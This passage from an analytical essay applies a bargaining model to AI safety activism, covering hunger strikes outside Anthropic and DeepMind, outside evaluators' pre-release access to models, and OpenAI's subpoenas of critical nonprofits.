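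Reichstadter held a hunger strike outside Anthropic in September 2025, after giving its chief executive, Dario Amodei, a letter asking him to stop developing the most advanced AI. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, and Denys Sheremet held another outside DeepMind in London. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that Trazzi stopped on the advice of two doctors after a fainting episode. Neither company is known to have conceded anything.

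The 2026 hunger striker is Elliot Callender, who is 22. He wants Anthropic to stop recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better versions of themselves. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists eight conditions and says that he would stop if any one of them were met:

1. Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, with an explanation of the risk.
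2. Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and puts at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty.
3. Governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI development.
4. California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement within the country.
5. Callender decides that his time would be better spent on something else.
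6. Somebody produces a credible new theory of how agents make decisions.
7. Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours.
8. His health falls below limits he has set for himself.

Anthropic could meet only the first two conditions by itself. The first, the warning, would be embarrassing and might put off some customers, but the company had already told investors in its share prospectus that AI could end humanity. Meeting the second would end its business. A second protester, Sky Parker, joined for a planned four-day fast, and *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that several others skipped their Thanksgiving meal in solidarity.

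*From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that the strike was in its tenth day on 2 December. Meeting any one condition would have ended it, so by then Anthropic had evidently accepted neither of the two within its power.

Over the year the protests became riskier for participants, but not consistently larger. Being willing to go to jail or go hungry shows strong commitment, but politicians also look at how many people turn out. Pho describes a gap between the urgency AI safety advocates express about the danger and their willingness to take drastic measures. Many of them may doubt that such measures work, and the record so far gives them little reason to change their minds.

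### What outside evaluators have obtained

Outside evaluators have obtained things that no protester has, chiefly access to models before their public release. AISI tests models from several developers under voluntary agreements. Under its 2025 agreement with DeepMind, the two will also share models, data and ideas and publish research together. Developers publish summaries of some outside reviews, as Google did for Gemini 3 Pro.

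This kind of access has also spread in the United States. According to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training, a government testing centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic already had similar ones. Developers share some models with the safeguards turned off so that testers can see what the models can do. The July march did not stop at Microsoft or xAI, so at least some companies seem to have given testers access without much protest at their own offices.

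But access to a company's models does not guarantee influence over its decisions. Google chooses its outside testers and decides what to do with their findings. For Gemini 3 Pro, they examined a similar but earlier version of the model, and Google concluded that their results agreed with its own and that its current approach was effective. Google may well be right, but the published account does not show that outsiders delayed or changed the release. Fortune also raised the concern that AISI might become less objective about a company that is now its research partner.

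Gemini 3 Pro is the only case in which protest may have led a company to accept or expand evaluators' work. Protesters against OpenAI and Anthropic mostly demanded an end to development, not evaluators who would help the companies release their models safely.

### Comparing the record with the bargaining model

In the bargaining model, offers are high because firms compete for a single endorsement. AI developers don't compete like this because AISI can test every company's models, so a developer that offers little access doesn't lose its place to a more generous rival.

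Evaluators don't exactly endorse the companies whose models they test, but a company can benefit somewhat from citing them. When politicians accused Google of breaking its promises, Google answered that AISI and others had tested the model. But if every developer can say the same, the claim won't win any of them many customers.

A better fit is the version of the model in which several cooperative groups undercut each other to work with one firm. Google says it picks testers for their expertise and experience, and an evaluator that demanded the power to delay a release could lose its place to one that did not. Government bodies are in a stronger position, because a company can't replace the British government with another supplier. This may be one reason AISI has obtained such broad access.

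#### Does working with evaluators protect a company?

Working with AISI has given Google almost no protection from protest, as the model predicts when campaigners' real aim is a pause. DeepMind had worked with AISI for more than a year when PauseAI protested at its London office, and the July march went to its San Francisco office seven months after the memorandum.

Safety promises can even attract protest. Google's signature in Seoul gave campaigners a standard to hold it to, though Google was a convenient target rather than the worst offender. Miller told TIME that PauseAI UK chose Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and that the group was also concerned about apparent violations elsewhere. At the time, xAI had published no safety report for its Grok 4 model, and OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took.

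#### Do campaigners go easier on the company with the better safety reputation?

In the privacy experiment, people playing the confrontational group went easier on the company that already had a policy. Protesters have still targeted Anthropic, which has tried harder than most developers to be known for safety. They have held two hunger strikes outside its offices, marched there and blocked its doors.

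Protesters may see Anthropic as the developer most likely to give in. In Baron and Diermeier's model, groups make larger threats against firms they believe to be responsive, and a company that admits its product could end humanity looks more responsive than one that dismisses the idea. Anthropic's admissions also make it easy to accuse of hypocrisy, as the protesters did when its shares began trading. But location may explain as much as reputation, since OpenAI and Anthropic are within walking distance of each other, and Stop AI's earlier blockades were at OpenAI. Anthropic's reputation hasn't spared it from protest, but the record doesn't show that it has made the protests worse.

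#### Can a protest cost as much as slowing down?

In the model, a firm never gives up more than it would lose from the campaign, except in exchange for an endorsement. So far, AI developers have lost very little from protests compared with what most protesters want them to give up.

Anthropic's shares closed 17 per cent up on the day it listed, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A protest that reduced this value by one ten-thousandth would have done $175 million of harm, and nothing suggests that the blockade did. By comparison, Callender's second condition includes 80 per cent of the roughly $81 billion raised in the share sale, or about $65 billion, as well as most of the company's revenue and an end to its research.

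Ferreira (2026), in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, quotes Callender as saying that it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to fast for 40 days or more, which would be campaign harm in the model's sense. But he has also sensibly promised to stop if his health gets too bad, so the company knows it can wait for him to stop.

The hunger striker plans to take his demand for a warning label to OpenAI if Anthropic accepts it. That makes the demand somewhat more attractive to Anthropic, because a rival would then face the same pressure. But accepting it would also show other activists that a hunger strike works on Anthropic, and the next hunger striker might demand more than a label.

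Protest could cost developers more if it made engineers leave or led governments to act. Suppose a testing law would cost Google $1 billion, and a letter from 63 politicians raised the chance of such a law by one percentage point. The letter's expected cost to Google would then be $10 million. That should be enough to make Google publish a safety report a few weeks earlier, but probably not to make it delay an important model by several months. This roughly matches the record, in which the one plausible gain cost the company little and demands that would cost more have made no progress.

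### How companies have hit back

Companies have mostly answered protests with statements, security measures or silence, but in 2025 OpenAI also subpoenaed several nonprofits, including Encode and The Midas Project, as part of its litigation with Elon Musk. Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was suing to stop it from becoming a more conventional company, a plan both nonprofits had also criticised.

OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics, and pointed out that Encode had filed a brief supporting his side. Both groups denied that he funded them. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to his home and that OpenAI also asked for his private messages about a California AI safety bill. An interest in Musk's money alone does not easily explain the request for those messages. The subpoenas also brought OpenAI bad publicity,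 and Joshua Achiam, one of its senior employees, criticised them publicly.

In the bargaining model, firms can only concede or endure the campaign, so the model doesn't include this kind of response. In one version of the model, four times the money does twice the harm. If a group had to spend half its budget on lawyers, the harm it could threaten would then fall by about 29 per cent, and cooperative groups could obtain less as a result.

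The subpoenas went to groups with moderate tactics, which write letters, publish research and lobby for laws. These groups keep records that a lawyer can request. The possibility of a subpoena for messages and funding records also makes it riskier for an evaluator to support a campaign privately, as the model implies it should, because the developer it depends on for access might find out.
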